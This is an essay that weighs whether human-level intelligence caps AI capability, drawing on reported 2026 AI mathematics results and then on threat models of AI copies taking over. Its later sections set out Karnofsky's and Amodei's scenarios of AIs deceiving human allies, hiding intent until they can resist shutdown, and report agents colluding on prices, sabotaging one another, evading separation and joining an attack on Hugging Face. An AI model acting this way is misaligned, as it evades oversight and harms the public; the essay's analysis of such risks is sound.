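The invariant subspace problem is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another. Take the rule that sends (a, b, c) to (0, a, b). It sends every list of the form (0, 0, c) to (0, 0, 0), which has the same form, so these lists make up an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the rule never leads out of. If the numbers are complex, every linear rule on finite lists of two or more numbers has an invariant subspace larger than zero and smaller than the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this is still true for infinitely long lists whose squares have a finite sum, if the rule can't stretch a list by more than some fixed factor. (They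 also required the subspace to contain its own limits.)

John von Neumann showed in the 1930s that every rule in one important class of rules on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. In the 1970s Per Enflo found a rule with no invariant subspace, but on a different kind of space. In 2023 he posted an argument that every rule on Hilbert space has one.

In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that one does. An internal version of Claude found the proof, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that the construction starts with finite spaces and rules like the one above, which turns every list into zeros after three uses. It then joins these into larger and larger systems with small adjustments, and in the limit no invariant subspace is left. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample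 to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about the right kind of space.

Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long. Specialists can follow an argument of that length, so people's difficulty was finding it rather than understanding it. This fits Deutsch's claim that people can understand whatever a machine discovers, but it counts against the idea that the best human minds are nearly as good as possible at making discoveries.

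### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

People have missed simple ideas before. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way schools teach it takes about n² steps, and around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Within about a week, a student called Anatoly Karatsuba had found one. To multiply 47 by 83, the school method needs four products: 4 × 8, 4 × 3, 7 × 8 and 7 × 3. Karatsuba's needs three:

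4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 3 = 21, (4 + 7) × (8 + 3) = 121

Subtracting the first two from the third gives 68, the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 3,200 + 680 + 21 = 3,901. Longer numbers can be split in half and the trick repeated on the pieces, which saves more multiplications each time. A child can follow this, yet people multiplied for thousands of years without noticing it.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast in 2019, and most experts thought no faster one existed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes slightly fewer steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The improvement is too small to be useful in practice, but it shows that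 experts had been wrong about the limit for 55 years.

The method appeared in one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that day. OpenAI had run an internal model on about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the average computing time at about three hours per solution.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, as one might separate a chord into notes. Since 1965, the standard method has taken about n log n steps for a signal with n samples. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) describes a November result, with a Lean proof, that reduces this to about n√(log n) and shows that no method of the standard kind can do better. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the count falls from roughly 20 million steps to 4.5 million. These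 figures leave out constant factors, which could make the new method slower in practice.

The task limit is known exactly here, which is rare outside simple games. For sixty years, the best human method fell short of that limit by a factor that grows with the size of the signal.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, that encodes where the prime numbers are. He conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss counts the primes up to x with an error smaller than

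√x × ln(x) / 8π

for every x above about 2,700. For x = 1,000,000 this is about 550. The true count is 78,498 and Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, so the error is only 129. Computers had checked many such cases, but nobody could show that the bound always holds.

Anthropic's first attempt to have Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis failed, and none of the 650 ideas from the first round worked. But Anthropic reported in August that the attempt had unintentionally produced a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros all lie within a fixed distance of that line.

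Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with a large share of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them in the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof needed a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one mathematical setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand in a row. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

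The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent groups certified it the next day using several checkers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't yet know what it is (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*).

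The proof may become readable. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes proofs that nobody has explained well from proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime. At 40 lines a page, the 17 million lines of code would fill 425,000 pages. But Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. At about 1,900 pages, that is very long but within what specialists have managed before.

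A person may also have been close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own, and released a draft of more than 900 pages the same day. The draft still has gaps. If he or others can fill them, a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, although Claude and Alpöge proved it first.

### Codes and proteins

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to prevent forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that effectively halved the strength of its keys. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

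Looking for weaknesses in HAWK is more like a contest for power than proving a theorem about primes is. The experts who reviewed HAWK were looking for weaknesses, so it is hard to argue that they hadn't thought to try. But they had other candidates to review, so they may have spent less time on HAWK than two years suggests.

AlphaFold is an older example of the same kind of lead. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For about two thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as the measurements. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a successor that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with unfamiliar proteins and drugs.

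AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had spent decades measuring, and it could not have worked without them. But biologists had the same structures in a public database and could not learn nearly as much from them.

### Insight or search?

It is tempting to ask whether AI solved these problems by having better ideas or by trying more of them. The two are partly interchangeable. If each idea has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k independent ideas works is

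1 − (1 − p)^k

A mathematician who tries one idea a week for ten years tries about 500. If one idea in a thousand works, the chance of success is 39%. Trying 5,000 such ideas raises it to 99%, and so does trying 500 ideas of which one in a hundred works. An observer who sees only the success rate therefore can't tell ten times the patience from ten times the insight. But patience alone is useless when the odds are like those of picking the Jacobian counterexample at random.

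Patience mattered in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output and credits "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it and so tried to prove it, while the model explored the possibility that it was false. Experts had also mostly believed the Jacobian conjecture and the n log n limit on multiplication, so part of AI's advantage may be that it spends time on things people consider hopeless.

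Sometimes it was enough to ask. OpenAI's August release solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of computing. Two models that were already public then solved one of the ten in ordinary chat sessions, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Those models had apparently been able to do it all along. (OpenAI also tried other major problems at the time and failed.)

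Breadth of knowledge is another advantage. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture applied tools from algebraic number theory to geometry, and few people know both subjects well. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. He told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with them but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. Some of the knowledge may have been borrowed without credit. Liu reports that researchers suspected that key ideas in the August results came from their own unpublished work.

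There is also some evidence of deeper insight. Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". The chain of √X lifts also doesn't sound like something anyone would reach by extending a known technique. But his colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Marcus also quotes, compares such systems to design software, which let architects draw more daring buildings but isn't a better architect than people are. The comparison suits the Riemann proof better than it suits OpenAI's October release. Alpöge chose the direction of the proof, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called Alpöge and the AI "a very skilled AI jockey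 riding a very fast AI horse". Most of the October results were produced without a person guiding the system in this way, whereas design software needs an architect's guidance to produce a finished design.

People are already building on AI results. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of Claude's two-thirds result, from September, and an October paper that raised the figure to 67.35%. Once mathematicians knew the result was true and had seen one proof, they needed only weeks to find another.

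### Is mathematics a special case?

Sceptics point out that these results come from fields where a computer can check the answer. A developer can train a model on millions of problems and reward it automatically for correct solutions, which is much harder to do for a task like running a hospital. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

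AI's own mistakes support this. A model that is brilliant when a checker catches its errors may be much less reliable without one. Only 127 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with formal proofs, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Liu and colleagues later ran an error-finding program on 11 of the preprints and found mistakes in every one.

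Mathematicians also do more than solve problems. Liu lists six stages of research, including choosing what to ask, understanding why an answer is true and explaining it to others. He thinks AI is strongest at solving problems. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics, argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians reward each other for solving problems only as a proxy for new understanding. If he is right, AI may be far ahead at solving problems but still behind at producing the understanding mathematicians value.

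These are good reasons not to assume that a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can do everything else. They don't show that people were near the limit in mathematics, because the ease of checking a proof helps explain how AI got so good but doesn't explain how good it is possible to be. The fields where answers are easy to check are also important, since they include much of software, code-breaking and chip design.

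The economy has changed surprisingly little so far. On Noahpinion, Smith wrote soon after the Jacobian result that productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and that there had been no major disruption to employment. He quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames bottlenecks such as governance. Simple arithmetic shows how strong such bottlenecks can be. If AI made a tenth of all work instant and free, and the rest took as long as before, the same people could produce only

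1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11

times as much. Research mathematics is far less than a tenth of all work. Technologies also take time to spread. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but it was the 1920s before electric motors supplied most of the power in American factories.

Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that human thinking is near its limit. It is better evidence for Mukunda's view that much of what happens in the world depends on factories, money and permission.

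### What is left of the ceiling claim?

The strong form of the ceiling claim is that no mind could do much better than the best people at anything important. The results in mathematics and cryptography refute this. Von Neumann worked on the invariant subspace problem, and generations of the best number theorists worked on the Riemann hypothesis. A lack of data was not what held them back. Chollet could still say that patience, speed and memory are advantages "besides intelligence", but that distinction would not have protected the people who relied on HAWK's security.

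The weak form of the ceiling claim is that no mind could do much better than the best people at every task. This is certainly true, since no one can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. It would still be true if a machine were far ahead of every human scientist, engineer and code-breaker but no better than a thoughtful person at everyday choices such as what to have for lunch.

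## Would a ceiling near Einstein make AI harmless?

Even if the strong form of the ceiling claim were true, and no machine could ever reason better than Einstein did, a machine with his ability would still differ from him in ways that affect how much it could do. His record would therefore be an incomplete guide to what the most capable machine could do.

### What Einstein lacked

Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity, in 1907, to the finished equations. He spent much of that time on wrong leads, and he had to ask a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help with geometry he had never learned. A machine with the same ability that ran ten times as fast could do the same work in less than ten months. Its owner could also run a thousand copies, each working on a different lead. The copies would not need sleep, and they would not have to die with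 a theory unfinished, as Einstein did in 1955. They also might not share his ordinary human wish for the species to continue.

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so a company would have to teach the model Grossmann's geometry only once. A copy's later discoveries are harder to share, because the copy has to write them down for the others or the company has to retrain the model.

Companies already use some of these advantages. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel. The model behind OpenAI's October 2026 release tried more open problems than any mathematician could seriously attempt in a lifetime.

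### Ten million years of thinking a year

If a company ran a million copies at ten times human speed, they would do

1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million person-years

of thinking every year. Einstein's working life lasted about 50 years, so this is 200,000 such careers a year. It is also slightly more than the world's researchers manage between them, since UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers in 2018. The figure is conservative in one respect. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so machines that never stopped would do over four times as much.

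But thinking can't replace every other kind of work. If 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project for three years, they put in 300,000 person-years, which the copies would match in 11 days. The copies still wouldn't have a bomb by then, because most of the project's workers were building and running factories.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to adding thinkers. If a fraction w of a project has to wait for experiments or other people, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

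1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose faster thinking can't shorten a tenth of the time a project takes. Thinking ten times as fast then makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. Even thinking ten million times as fast makes it just under 10 times as fast, so a ten-year project always takes at least a year.

General relativity had a delay of this kind. The theory predicts how far the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers at the time could only measure during a total eclipse. They did so in 1919, more than three years after Einstein finished the equations, and no amount of thinking could have made the eclipse happen sooner. But Einstein could test the theory against the orbit of Mercury immediately, because astronomers had noticed in 1859 that the orbit didn't fit Newton's laws. So the fraction of a project that has to wait depends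 partly on how good the thinker is at finding existing evidence.

Amdahl's law also limits how fast each project can go, not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories, the copies could finish a thousand ten-year projects in the same year. Some kinds of work also involve hardly any waiting. Claude's attack on HAWK took only days, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. If only 1% of the time a task takes is unavoidable waiting, extra thinking can speed it up by at most a hundredfold.

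### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a workforce like this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Einstein was a genius in only one or two fields, so Amodei's geniuses are somewhat above the ceiling supposed here, at least in breadth.

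Amodei does not expect these AI systems to transform the world overnight. He treats intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, where more of one input helps only until another runs short. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may also be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and physics limits what is possible.

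He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speed-up, the most that Amdahl's law allows when a tenth of the work can't be sped up. He expects this much because a small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

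Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. Both average 100 years of progress per year, but a decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments, with many projects running side by side, while a single year leaves hardly any time to repeat an experiment that went wrong.

Legal and ethical limits would not necessarily hold back a dangerous AI. Amodei notes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. An AI without such values could ignore rules that slow human scientists, such as those for medical trials, although it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

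In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses who can take ten mental actions for every one of ours, and writes that they would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. He compares them with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Those states had armies, farmland and factories from the start, but Amodei argues that AI systems could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design their own robots. He also doubts that they would need bodies, since people often carry out the wishes of somebody they have never met. He gives no calculation for the "fairly good shot", and considers the key question to be whether the AI would choose to try.

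### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems are only about as capable as people. He argues that they could still defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He deliberately leaves aside why they would want to.

His estimate of their number rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training a human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for a total of

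10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 320 million years

This is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These numbers are guesses about a system that somebody might build around 2036, and Amodei's figure for the same calculation is "millions". But even if each copy took a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be about three million.

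Karnofsky thinks such a population could earn money, rent more computers, and recruit or deceive human allies until people could no longer switch it off. He asks readers to imagine a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. The comparison slightly understates the human advantage, because AI systems run on our power stations, whereas we could not reach the other planet's. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects that hostile ones would mostly behave well until they had a real chance, just as people planning a revolution mostly avoid hopeless attacks.

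This is a persuasive argument that human-level ability doesn't guarantee safety. It is less persuasive as a forecast because it assumes that the copies all share a goal and that nobody can discover this during the years when they behave well.

### What copies and sensors could do for the economy

Noah Smith uses economics to make a similar argument about numbers. Writing on Noahpinion in 2026, he allows that individual intelligence may already have reached diminishing returns, but argues that machines could still transform the economy because their main advantages come from being computers. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas anyone with money can build another data centre. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in the middle of any city.

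Smith's other example is knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because it consists of countless small tricks known to different employees, who may not notice they are using them. Smith thinks a company could record its workers with cameras, gloves and sensors, and that AI could combine the recordings and suggest improvements. The AI would need to handle an enormous amount of data, but it would not need to be especially brilliant.

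Smith is writing about productivity and assumes that the machines will work for people, but his example also matters if they do not. A million Einsteins who had read every book could not make a Zeiss mirror, so unwritten knowledge is one thing that keeps machines dependent on us. Companies will have good commercial reasons to record all of this knowledge, since doing so would raise productivity, but it would also weaken that protection.

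### Haven't large organisations already tried this?

Large companies and governments already combine the work of thousands of clever people without destroying the world. In her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that the standard argument for AI danger applies almost word for word to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end civilisation. Grace concludes that anyone who thinks AI is different needs to explain how.

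She suggests some candidates herself, and the most important seems to be that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. A company that planned to kill everyone would have to get the plan past its own staff, who could refuse, resign or call the police. Employees also have families and ambitions of their own, so they often work against each other. A million copies of one model might all refuse a monstrous order, but if the first copy went along with it, the others probably would too.

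Size is another difference. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million staff, most of whom work in shops. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be closer in number to the population of a large country.

The history of companies is also less comforting than it sounds, because one company ruled the people it completely depended on. The East India Company, a British trading firm, conquered much of India in the 18th and early 19th centuries. Its army reached about 260,000 men, most of them Indians whom it paid to fight.

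### Do a million copies make a million minds?

A thousand scientists bring a thousand backgrounds to a problem, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Suppose that many copies estimate the same quantity and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging n of them is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a million copies and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 10. A company that asked a million copies for advice would do no better than one that asked ten equally good advisers who had nothing in common.

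*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of how alike its agents are. ZenML's summary of the experiments, *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* (2026), reports that 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a game the same name. In another test, agents sharing a queue all found the same way to get ahead. They sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Groups of agents also spent 12 hours at a time building games, with poor results whether or not one agent was in charge.

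So a million Einsteins would not produce a million different theories. But the formula applies to combining opinions on one question, which most work doesn't require. Copies that each read a different document or test a different material can be useful without disagreeing. Their owner could also give them different instructions, or mix several models.

Thinking alike can help agents act together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing rival sellers began to fix prices almost as soon as they could talk privately, and they still did so when they could see only each other's public prices. Thinking alike would also make a flaw dangerous, because a fault in one copy, unlike untrustworthiness in one person, is probably shared by all the others.

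### Who holds the resources?

People own the data centres, the power stations and the bank accounts. Grace thinks this matters a lot, because most of what an individual can do depends on their place in society. Somebody whom others employ, pay and trust can do far more than an equally clever outcast. She expects the owners of AI systems to sell the work the systems produce and keep the money. If so, a system could do the work of thousands of geniuses without owning anything.

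AI systems that own no property could still use other people's. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems in charge of more and more equipment simply because it is profitable. An owner who can no longer run the business without these systems has less control over it than legal ownership implies.

Grace adds that it matters how much of the machines' work serves their own ends. If 99.99% of the ten million person-years of work each year went to tasks people set, the remaining 1,000 would equal the yearly work of an organisation with 1,000 employees. A group that size could not defeat humanity in a year, but it could do a lot of damage if nobody noticed it.

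### Would other AIs oppose them?

Karnofsky accepts that other AI systems might stop a single rogue system, as LeCun expects, or a single ambitious company. But he worries that AI systems might have more in common with each other than with us, in which case only how the machines as a group compared with people would matter.

There is evidence for both views. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory tasks on the same project, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. More capable models were no better at making peace, and often locked their rivals out before trying to negotiate.

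However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the agents did not free ride and often helped each other even when this set back their own tasks, though they also had conflicts and shared a false belief about how OpenAI would score them.

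How much agents gain from cooperating is less clear. Anthropic compared agents that searched separately for software flaws with a group that shared its findings. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that coordination probably matters more in real attacks, where one agent can build on what another has achieved.

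Whether an AI system sides with people therefore seems to depend more on its goals than on the fact that it is an AI. Copies of a suspect model would be poor guards against it, because they might have the same fault. Models from a different company would be less likely to share it.

### What survives of the argument from Einstein?

The argument's point about level fails because Einstein's record shows what one mind of his ability did in one human lifetime, with one body and a job. It is very weak evidence of what a million such minds could do working day and night, even if none of them ever had a thought beyond his ability.

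The point about motive still holds because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. A million copies with no wish to rule are no more dangerous in that respect than one. But copying increases the number of machines acting on whatever motives the original has, or on their owner's motives if the copies are perfectly obedient.

The point about dependence on others also holds, and the ceiling strengthens it. Machines no smarter than Einstein would be less likely to invent a way to manage without human workers, so they would need our factories, skills and permission for longer. The length of that period would depend largely on how quickly people handed those things over.
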